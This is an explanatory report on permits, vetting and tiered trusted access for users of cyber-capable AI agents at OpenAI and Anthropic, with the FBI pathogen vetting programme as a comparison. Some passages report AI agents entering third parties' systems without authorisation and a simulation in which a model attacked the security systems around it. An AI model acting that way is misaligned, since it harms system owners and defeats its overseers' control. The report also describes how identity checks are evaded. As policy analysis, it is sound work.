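# Licensing, certification and supervised access for people who use advanced AI agents

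## What a permit to use an AI agent is, and what it is meant to guarantee

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, rather than just answering a question as a chatbot does. It uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal (where programmers type commands). *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for people who run public services, lists finding, booking, buying and appealing among the jobs people already give to agents. The models behind these agents once completed a few lines of code at a time. By February 2026, they could work alone for hours or even days, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Some can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and their makers restrict who can use that ability.

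A permit, in the general sense, is any approval that a person or organisation needs before using a given AI system or one of its capabilities. Permits differ in who gives the approval and what the applicant has to show.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Any approval that someone needs before use | The induction a gym demands before a new member may lift weights |
| Licence | A permit that the law requires, so that acting without it is an offence | A driving licence |
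| Certification | A formal statement that someone has met a standard | A first-aid certificate |
| Registration | A record of the user's identity, with no test of skill or intent | Showing a passport to buy a SIM card |
| Supervised access | Use only under the direction, observation or review of another responsible person or body | A learner driver with a qualified driver in the next seat |

People most often confuse licences with certificates. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) explains that licences to practise an occupation in the United States usually come from state law, and that almost one job in four needs one. Certificates come from a non-governmental body such as a professional association. A certificate doesn't keep anyone out by itself, but it becomes a barrier when an employer requires it for hiring, or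 when a provider (the company that runs an AI system and controls access to it) requires it to open an account. AI companies' "trusted access" schemes are private permits of this sort. Someone the company turns down has broken no law, but the model still refuses the requests that the permit would have allowed.

### Developer, model, user, agent

Arguments about "licensing AI" often confuse four things that a licence could cover. Aviation regulators separate some of them by certifying the type of aircraft and licensing the pilot separately, and neither approval can substitute for the other.

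A licence for the developer could bind a company or an individual engineer. The precedent for licensing individuals is poor. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, over the objections of the main American computing society, and a national exam followed in 2013. Hadley reports that only 81 candidates took the exam before the examiners dropped it in 2019.

Licensing the model means testing the product. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme for this, based on the American procedure for approving new types of aircraft. A firm would need the regulator's authorisation before training a model above a large threshold of computation. During training, the firm and the regulator would write a list of requirements and plan an experiment to test each one. The firm would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would allow release only if the model met the requirements.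 Approval would come with a card listing the conditions for lawful deployment. These could in principle include limits on who may use the model, which would link the model's licence to permits for its users.

The agent itself could also hold the licence, as a practitioner does. McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that every agent in public service should carry an identity that ties it to an accountable person or institution, and a mandate with limits, an end date and a single place where someone can revoke it. In Loosemore's version, the organisation that receives the agent's requests would check the operator's digital signature, check that the user's permission covers the exact action, and then apply its own limits. Both schemes resemble a professional licence in establishing whose agent it is and what it may do, but they include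 no examination to test whether it does the work well.

The rest of the discussion concerns the user: the person or organisation that sets the agent to work.

### How the idea moved from developers to users

The proposals of 2023 hardly covered users. Altman (2023), the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the government in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release of AI models" above a capability threshold. According to the same testimony, OpenAI applied one set of usage policies to all its customers, and used automated detection and human reviewers to look for violations after customers had access.

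In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed requiring a government licence to deploy the most capable models widely, and possibly a second one to develop them. The licences could apply either to the activity or to the company. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and feared that it would overburden developers if governments imposed it on the systems of the day. One precedent they cited, the US Federal Select Agent Program, requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, and imposes security checks and inspections. It is closer to a user permit than to a drug company's licence, because it covers people who handle the pathogens and toxins, whether or not they manufacture them.

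*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides frontier AI development into hardware, training and deployment, any of which could need a licence. In its worked example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it, but the customer would not need a licence.

A 2023 article in Time argued that only vetted and trained users should have access to dangerous AI systems, much as armed forces qualify people to handle weapons. A proposal for an "AI driver's licence" followed in 2024. Both had little to do with how people got access at the time.

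The capability on offer changed in 2026. In February, OpenAI reasoned that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from an attacker who wants to break into it. A filter that reads only the words has to treat the two alike, so it either obstructs the defender by refusing or helps the attacker by complying. Knowing who is asking is one way to solve this problem, so OpenAI began a pilot of an "identity and trust-based framework". By April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) held that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The company added tiers of access, each with its own entry conditions, and offered users in the highest a variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuses less.

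The US government applied the same criterion in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order lapsed within the month.

The company schemes differ from the 2023 proposals in their effect as well as their target. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to add a restriction where there was none, whereas OpenAI's permit relaxes the company's existing safeguards, the refusals and automatic filters that limit what a model will do. Whether a user permit is a restriction or a relaxation depends on what access people have without one.

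### Four things a permit might guarantee

A permit requires the applicant to give up time and privacy, and it costs the issuer money. It is worthwhile only if it makes something true, or at least much more likely, that would otherwise be in doubt. A permit could offer any of four guarantees: that someone identifiable is accountable for the use, that the user does not intend harm, that the user is competent, and that the user is safe from the agent. Each requires different evidence, and a scheme can provide one while failing completely at another.

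Accountability is the most modest, and probably the easiest to deliver. It means that after something goes wrong an investigator can get from the damage to a name. Time suggested a unique identifier for holders of certain qualifications, like the number on a driving licence, so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse. Several links have to hold for this to work:

- The name on the record belongs to a real person, and that person made the application.
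- The account stays in that person's hands.
- The provider keeps logs that connect what the agent did with the account.
- Somebody has the power, and the will, to impose a penalty.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes OpenAI's government ID check and "know-your-customer" screening, the kind of identity check that banks run. From 1 September 2026, individual members must also log in with a passkey held in a physical device, or return to ordinary access. Logs are harder to guarantee than identity, because some customers use models under terms that leave the provider with no record of their requests. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on such use. It had the same concern about customers who arrive through another company's platform, where it may not be able to see who the user is or what the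 model is being used for. Even when a provider has logs, the organisation that suffers the damage may not know they exist, because an agent working inside its user's own browser session may, as Loosemore points out, look exactly like the user to the website it visits.

Nobody can inspect an applicant's intent, so vetting checks their identity, background, affiliation and stated purpose instead. The guarantee holds only if these checks separate harmful users from harmless ones better than the wording of a request does. They must also remain reliable after approval, when the holder may change jobs, fall out with an employer or have the account stolen.

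The value of a permit also depends on how easily a refused applicant can go elsewhere. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong cyber capabilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run them without a provider's permission. Time had conceded in 2023 that qualifications may make things harder for people intent on harm without stopping them. That added difficulty helps against an opportunist, but much less against a patient, well-funded criminal group, which is the threat most defenders worry about.

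Vetting does nothing about well-meaning people who do not understand the tool, such as Time's example of a lawyer who has ChatGPT prepare a legal brief. A permit can guarantee competence if lack of skill causes the harm, an examiner can define the skill, and a test can identify the people who have it. The user must also still be making decisions that skill could improve, which is less clear when an agent works for hours between human decisions. And the skill must still apply to newer models than the one the user learned on. OpenAI opened its pilot alongside one model in early February and was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber within ten weeks. In April, it gave know-your-customer checks and identity verification as examples of entry criteria, which provide evidence of an applicant's identity but not of her ability to judge the agent's work.

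The last possible purpose of a permit is to protect its holder. An agent with access to someone's email and bank card can send the wrong message, give away private data or spend money, and much of the loss falls on the user. Age limits on alcohol likewise exist partly to protect the drinker. A permit protects its holder only if the harm falls mainly on the user, the issuer can recognise the people at risk or teach them beforehand, and turning people away does less damage than the agent would have done. For ordinary consumers, such a permit seems hard to justify because limits on the action itself are less burdensome. Loosemore recommends a spending cap, a fresh confirmation before anything important, a receipt and a way to undo actions, all of which work whether or not the user has passed a course.

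### The agent's own conduct

A user permit does not guarantee that the agent will behave well. A driving test likewise doesn't check the brakes of the car the driver will later buy, which is why most countries inspect cars separately.

*How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists cases in which agents entered third parties' real systems during training or evaluation, including Australia's Medicare statistics service. In that case, according to McMullen, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure behind a Services Australia statistics portal in June 2026, and the agency learned of it from OpenAI in September. The agent's user was its developer, and it is hard to imagine a permit scheme rejecting OpenAI as unidentifiable, malicious or unskilled at running its own agents. The agency did eventually know whom to hold responsible, but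 only three months after the access, which this accountability had not prevented.

A competent user may still notice trouble sooner than a careless one and stop the agent, but only if she can see what the agent is doing and has time to act.

A hypothetical applicant, a security engineer at a network of hospitals, wants an agent that can find and exploit flaws in the hospitals' software, because a flaw gets repaired faster once someone has shown that it allows a break-in. An ordinary account is not enough, since the provider's safeguards block much of this work. On paper she is close to the ideal candidate. OpenAI said in its April announcement that people who protect critical infrastructure and public services are among those it wants to reach.

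When a security tester applies for a permit to use an agent on hospital systems, the first concern is her intent. The provider can't tell from a request to break into a patient database whether it came from her or an extortion gang, so it has to decide based on who she is. Accountability also matters, and the provider must consider whether she or her employer should hold the permit. So does competence, because an exploit that is harmless on a test copy could shut down a monitor on a ward. Protecting the user is barely a concern, since the damage would fall on patients, who neither applied for the permit nor agreed to the risk. The permit also wouldn't stop the agent from following a connection, while testing the records system, into the network of a supplier that never consented to a test, though it would help the supplier find out whom to contact.

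## How AI companies grant access by tier

Before a provider vets anyone, it has to decide which uses need a permit. That can depend on the model's capabilities, the user's task, or the sector the user works in. OpenAI and Anthropic use all three criteria at once, which is a large part of why their schemes are hard to follow.

### What triggers the need for a permit

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under a company policy called the Preparedness Framework. The highest grade in cybersecurity is Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two ways for a model to reach it. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

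A capability trigger works before release. The company tests the model once, and the result applies to every later user, whatever their stated purpose. But the trigger depends on how accurately the company tests its own model. GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the test's contents had leaked into the training data, so it built a second version from 20 more recent flaws. Earlier, in August, OpenAI could say only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it delayed parts of Astra's development while it gathered more evidence.

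A threshold also doesn't determine who may use the model. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its Critical rating, but blocked the most dangerous functions for nearly everyone.

When the need for a permit depends on the task, the burden falls only on people who do risky work. Cycode, a software security company in Anthropic's permit scheme, says a permit can unlock blocked requests that are part of a defender's job, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but not those with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. People need no permit to review their own code.

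Software has to recognise the task, which is difficult. OpenAI warned that Astra's automatic checks might stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. An attacker can also spread a forbidden task over several innocent-looking conversations, which is presumably why OpenAI's safeguards now take account of more than one conversation at a time.

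The remaining option is to favour people who protect something the public depends on. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise access for organisations such as water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants recipients to use it within six months. Choosing recipients by sector makes some sense because attacks on these organisations can hurt many people, and official registries can help confirm who they are. But a job at a power company is poor evidence of what someone will do with an exploit, and a volunteer who maintains free software used by half of a country's hospitals may not belong to any protected sector. Anthropic's guide to its own scheme, *Cyber Verification Program*,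 says that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier.

Requiring permits only for certain tasks is the least burdensome approach for most of the public, since people who never ask for an exploit never need a permit. OpenAI decides whether a user needs a permit based on the task, and how hard the permit is to get based on the model's capability.

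### One permit or several

The simplest scheme has one class of permit, so applicants know what access they will get if approved, and reviewers have only one decision to make. Anthropic ran its scheme this way until October 2026. Professionals doing legitimate dual-use work could apply for free to have fewer interruptions when using its Opus and Sonnet models.

A single entry standard is hard to set because it has to cover every task. A standard strict enough for a team that attacks power grids with permission shuts out a volunteer who wants to confirm a bug, while one loose enough for the volunteer lets everyone who passes use the most dangerous functions. OpenAI said in April that broad access to general models can coexist with finer controls on riskier capabilities, backed by stronger verification and a clearer view of how people use them.

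Having several tiers also lets a provider decide easy cases quickly. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days and for the next within two weeks. Someone who applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one can start work at the lower tier while the review continues.

The drawback is complexity. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called OpenAI's April announcement "difficult to follow", and the scheme has grown considerably since. By late November, whether a request was allowed could depend on the organisation's tier, the model, whether an administrator had enabled the user, and whether the user had switched the permit on. Each boundary between classes is also another place where honest work can be misclassified.

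Both companies started with a simple arrangement and added classes within months. Neither has published a comparison showing whether the extra classes reduced misuse, so this is evidence of little more than what the companies found workable.

### Trusted Access for Cyber, from February to June

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with two routes. Individuals could go through an automated ID check. Willison says the company Persona processes these checks. Security teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme. OpenAI continued to prohibit data theft, malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing on both routes.

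In April, OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less often, for the highest tiers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes an added ability to analyse compiled software without the original source code. Most programs reach their users in compiled form, and defenders use this ability to look for malware in programs that somebody else wrote.

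OpenAI also promised in April to use clear, objective criteria and to automate decisions over time, because it did not think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Its practice has been less objective. The factors listed on the help page it published by June include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure and probably easier for a large security vendor to demonstrate than for a hospital.

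OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how responses change with the level of access. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The default model refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks which version is installed. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on, but declines the user's request to try it on a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out that request, breaks into the test machine and reports what it found. OpenAI picked these examples, so they show where it meant to set limits, not how reliably the models keep to them.

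By June, the help page described three levels.

| Level | Safeguards | Intended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Standard | Reviewing and patching code, working out how someone might attack a system, general defence |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | More precise, for verified defenders | Confirming and ranking flaws, analysing malware, building systems that detect attacks, checking that patches work |
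| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised break-in tests, imitating real attackers, developing exploits, searching networks for intruders |

OpenAI might require an applicant to describe her organisation's security capabilities, the work she wanted to do and the account she would use. It reviewed each request before enabling access, and buying a contract did not guarantee approval.

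As a condition of approval, permit holders could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, and they had to accept a policy that also treats exceeding that permission as abuse. This rule depends heavily on the holder's honesty, since a request to attack a server looks the same whether or not its owner has agreed. Permit holders also could not resell access, pass it on or build it into anything for outsiders. Without that ban, vetting records would identify the reseller but not the person using the access.

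Under the last condition, trusted access did not include Zero Data Retention by default, and customers had to ask about it separately. Zero Data Retention is OpenAI's name for terms under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests. According to OpenAI's November help page, approved customers can use its newest cyber model without retention if they set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

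### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

By the summer, Trusted Access for Cyber had become the access system for Daybreak, OpenAI's wider range of security products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates, at OpenAI and elsewhere. On 10 August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing, exploit development and similar tasks.

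The tiers relax different safeguards. A model can be trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters around the model can also block them. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's main model, but kept its trained refusals. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a different model trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, so a Blue permit made little difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older specialist model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for its intended work, because OpenAI built the test from requests it reserves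 for Red.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, the higher tier's model, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another internal test, which asked models to find flaws in a body of code and write them up. OpenAI thinks this was because the Cyber model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. A team that mostly needs to find and repair flaws may lose little by staying on the Blue tier.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. The process in OpenAI's November help page runs as follows:

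- The applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan.
- She registers at least two secure ways to sign in, one of them a physical security key.
- She saves recovery keys and signs in again. Passwords and codes sent by text or email stop working, and if she loses every key she may lose the account.
- She verifies her identity and chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak.
- She checks whether OpenAI has approved her, since completing the steps does not guarantee it.

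OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October to start using a physical key, a month longer than it had first announced.

An organisation applies once, through an administrator. Approval takes effect only after the administrator chooses which employees or projects get access. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also turn on a Daybreak switch, which is off by default. This extra step is inconvenient, but it keeps the usual safeguards on during an approved employee's routine work, so a mistake or a stolen session is less likely to involve the permissive setting.

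### Working for clients without giving them access

The June rules barred permit holders from giving outside customers access or using their own access in customer-facing work. In August, OpenAI expanded a programme for serving customers (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Accenture, IBM, Cisco, Cloudflare and other approved partners may use Blue or Red in client work and build the models into their security products. Clients receive the findings and help with repairs, but only the partner has access to the model.

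OpenAI has kept its June rule forbidding ordinary permit holders to serve outsiders, and its help page directs companies that want to do so to the partner programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists that programme among the original parts of Daybreak in June, so the ban and the exception seem to have coexisted from early on. The June page allowed someone to test a system she did not own if she had explicit authorisation, but it limited access to internal users and internal work. A consultant with a client's written permission could therefore meet the authorisation requirement and still break the internal-use rule.

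The arrangement helps small organisations, which can have their systems tested without passing OpenAI's vetting or employing anyone who knows how to run a cyber agent. OpenAI has fewer, larger permit holders to watch, but it has to rely on partners to know their clients and keep each test within its agreed limits. The safeguards "can include" identity checks, a defined scope, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which of these every partner must apply.

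Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer it towards harm. Someone who can receive only a particular output, such as a patch, has much less room to do that. The argument is stronger for patches than for lists of flaws, since an attacker can use a flaw until the software's owner repairs it. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, therefore uses the Mythos 5 model to scan only code that the customer owns.

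Anthropic also distinguishes services from products more explicitly than OpenAI does. In a managed service, the security firm's staff operate the model and review the results before the client sees them. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. An unconstrained product might let them write their own instructions. In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By early December, it also accepted them for constrained products in its lowest tier, provided that it could retain the data, but still not for unconstrained products. Each service or product needs its own approval.

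OpenAI has moved faster here. Its partners announced more than 35 products and services on one day in September, according to Help Net Security.

### Why so few people got Astra's strongest functions

OpenAI released Astra to the public in September with strict safeguards. When OpenAI tested the model with requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said only "a small group of alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, with Blue members to follow. The announcement did not name the testers or explain how OpenAI chose them.

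OpenAI was cautious because of the Critical rating. Its policy required safeguards strong enough to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems, and it expected the first version of those safeguards to block more legitimate work than it wanted. Relaxing them for thousands of Blue members would have spread the new ability widely before OpenAI had seen much of how people used it. A small group limits the damage if the vetting fails, but it also gives the earliest advantage to whoever the company selects.

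OpenAI was worried about Astra itself as well as its users. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI still added automatic monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions.

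OpenAI also gives some users less access than the public gets. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

OpenAI only partly delivered the promised extension to Blue. By the end of November, Blue users could get fewer refusals on Astra only if their organisation also held Red approval. OpenAI had put the same limit on GPT-6.1 Sol, and it required the Red permit itself for two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue still relaxed the safeguards on older and less restricted models, including GPT-6 Sol, so the same permit can do less for its holder on each new flagship model.

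OpenAI added another level on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research that it also rated Critical. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Red customers got it first and that requests must by default come from approved networks. Organisations with a Red permit still need OpenAI's separate approval to use this model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of a set of remote-exploit tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

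The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a complaint from some researchers, first reported by TechCrunch, that Blue's limits leave defenders worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. How serious this is depends on how far the open models lag behind. If they can already do what Blue refuses to do, its refusals slow defenders without hindering attackers. If they can't, the refusals may still protect systems that nobody has patched yet.

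### Anthropic's Mythos models and its three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to a small group of organisations responsible for some of the world's most critical software. The programm, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before models with similar abilities became generally available or reached criminals. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public but blocked dual-use cyber work. Meanwhile, its Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals.

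In October, Anthropic brought these arrangements together. Its verification scheme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
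| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight software and bank transfer networks | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. It moved existing Glasswing members to that tier without a new review for current models. In early December, high demand was making Red Team reviews take longer than the target. If an organisation exceeds its allowance in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

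Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier, including the highest. It also requires an organisation's own testers to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance, which is more specific than OpenAI's general rule about authorisation.

The two companies' schemes would affect the hospital engineer in much the same way. She could apply for the lower tier herself at either company, but her employer would have to apply for her to develop exploits. Both companies have decided that the organisation should be responsible for the riskiest work, even though an individual does it.

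Anthropic and OpenAI differ more over which organisations they trust. According to its October guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. OpenAI's approved users include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also names NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

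Anthropic and OpenAI also treat records differently. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain data to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations. It excludes from the scheme most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, because Bedrock does not yet let Anthropic's staff review what the automatic systems flag. OpenAI worried in April about having less visibility on other companies' platforms, but in August it began offering both Daybreak tiers through Bedrock (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

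A Claude user with the highest cyber permit faces the same biology safeguards as before, even though biology requests can be just as ambiguous as cyber ones. This is sensible because a record of authorised break-in tests does not show that someone should get help with pathogens.

### What the companies have and haven't published

OpenAI says that by early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. It does not give separate figures for Blue and Red. Anthropic's programme guides give the maximum number of users per organisation but not the number of organisations.

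Some outside evidence suggests that access helps defenders. The EU's cybersecurity agency and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. The people who maintain the software assessed 88 of the possible flaws they found and confirmed 95% as genuine. Poland's national response team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of a router manufacturer, MikroTik, which then released fixes. Human experts took part in both cases, so the results can't show what the models would have achieved alone.

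The evidence on safety is weaker. The completion rates for Blue and Red come from OpenAI's internal test. In the same test, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted limits in 0.07% of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. International Business Times notes that independent verification of the model's results is still limited.

Neither company has disclosed in its announcements or programme guides how many applicants it has rejected, how many permits it has withdrawn, or how many permit holders it has caught misusing their access. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts to use its models for harm, but gave no number and did not say whether any came from approved users. If it reported no misuse by permit holders, that could mean the vetting works, the monitoring misses it, or attackers don't apply.

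## Checking who the applicant is and what they intend

OpenAI and Anthropic can use the kinds of checks already used in banks, laboratories and government security clearances. A thorough check would require proof of identity and affiliation, a background search, a statement of purpose, and evidence that the applicant has authority over the systems or materials she wants to work on. Only the statement of purpose is directly about intent, and the applicant writes it herself.

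### What each step can show

To prove identity, an applicant usually photographs a government document and then her own face. A match makes it likely that a real person with that name took part in the application, but it does not show who will use the account later or whether she is applying on somebody else's behalf. A provider can also limit how often one document is used. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, OpenAI described a check in April 2025 that lets one ID verify only one organisation every 90 days, so somebody who rents out a passport can use it to verify about four organisations a year.

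A live video call is harder to fake than a photograph, but an applicant can still get around it by having someone else take the call. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of deceptive dating apps whose operator paid real people to make the video calls that its AI personas couldn't. The operator used these workers to fool customers, but they could also take identity-check calls for applicants.

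Proof of affiliation can be a work email address, a call to the employer or an entry in an official register. It shows that an organisation exists and knows the applicant, and it gives the provider somebody else to hold responsible. An unchecked claim of affiliation is very weak evidence. One user in China posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector while having Claude draft specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon.

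A background search finds past conduct only if the person was caught and the searcher can read the records from the place where it happened. It works best on repeat offenders with long local histories. It finds little about a 22-year-old, a first-time offender, or an immigrant whose court records are in another country.

Applicants can easily lie about their purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow, who Anthropic thinks was probably buying for government and defence customers, said an order of magnetometers was for civilian biomedical work. Sincere applicants can also be wrong about what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. An applicant's stated purpose is still useful, because a reviewer can later compare it with what the agent did.

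Evidence that the applicant is authorised matters most for cyber work, where the owner's permission separates a security test from a crime. A provider can ask the applicant to prove that she controls a website by placing a code on it, but an intruder who has already broken in could do the same. A signed letter from the owner is better evidence, if someone checks that the signatory exists and has the power to give permission. Shared systems complicate this because a company may own a machine, rent the server it connects to and leave maintenance to a third firm.

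### The FBI's check on people who handle pathogens

The US select agent programme has checked individuals since 2003. Workers can apply only through a laboratory. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the laboratory first registers and names a responsible official, who gives each worker an identifying number and reviews and signs the worker's form. The form goes to the FBI with the worker's fingerprints.

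Analysts there search criminal, immigration, military, mental health and classified records. FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the facts that disqualify an applicant, among them:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- unlawful drug use
- commitment to a mental institution
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
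- reasonable suspicion of links to terrorism or of acting for a foreign power.

The analysts don't have to judge the applicant's character. This makes the check predictable, but it also makes some refusals hard to connect with bioterrorism. For example, a scientist who has used cannabis in the past year is ineligible even if her state allows it.

The FBI had completed 88,536 assessments by July 2024 and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6%. The early figures give some idea of who they were. *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the FBI had restricted 72 applicants by December 2004, more than 50 of them because of felony convictions. It had restricted one as an agent of a foreign power and none for a link to terrorism. Six of the 20 who appealed won. These figures can't show whether any of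 the restricted applicants would have misused a pathogen.

For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported no thefts from its 230 registered organisations. Laboratories reported nine losses, of which eight were record-keeping errors; in the other case, the laboratory recovered the missing material. These results look good, but they can't be attributed to vetting alone, because the programme also carried out 196 inspections that year and the pathogens are kept in secured laboratories. An AI provider has no equivalent physical safeguard once it approves a user.

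The programme's first months show how hard it can be to check many applicants at once. Applications arrived late, and 41% of those received before the November 2003 deadline lacked a form, some data or legible fingerprints. Two weeks before the deadline, the FBI replaced 18 experienced temporary staff with nine permanent ones, and its capacity fell from about 1,200 assessments a month to 500. At that rate, checking 100,000 applicants would take more than 16 years. The regulators dealt with the backlog by letting people with complete applications work under provisional approval before the FBI had finished checking them. The FBI cleared the backlog by mid-2004 and then usually took 45 days or less.

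A registration system also vets only those who register. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a secondary account of a federal notice, reports that select agents have been found in unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003. These discoveries don't necessarily mean that anyone intended harm, but the pathogens were outside the system that vets people.

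For an AI provider, the programme's best feature is that it keeps track of people after approving them. The FBI gets an automatic notice if an approved person is arrested. Approved people keep the same identifying number when they change employer, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, and some laboratories run their own suitability assessments in addition to the FBI's. A private company would struggle to get automatic notice of arrests, but it could ask employers to report departures and could repeat its own checks at intervals.

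One kind of vetting also does not easily replace another. In 2003, the Defense Department asked to exempt 400 people who already held security clearances from the pathogen check. A working group refused because the law allowed no such exemption. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General then compared the two checks and found that the pathogen check left out the interviews with references and former spouses that were part of a top-secret clearance investigation, but searched terrorism and immigration databases that the clearance did not routinely cover.

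### Know-your-customer checks in banking

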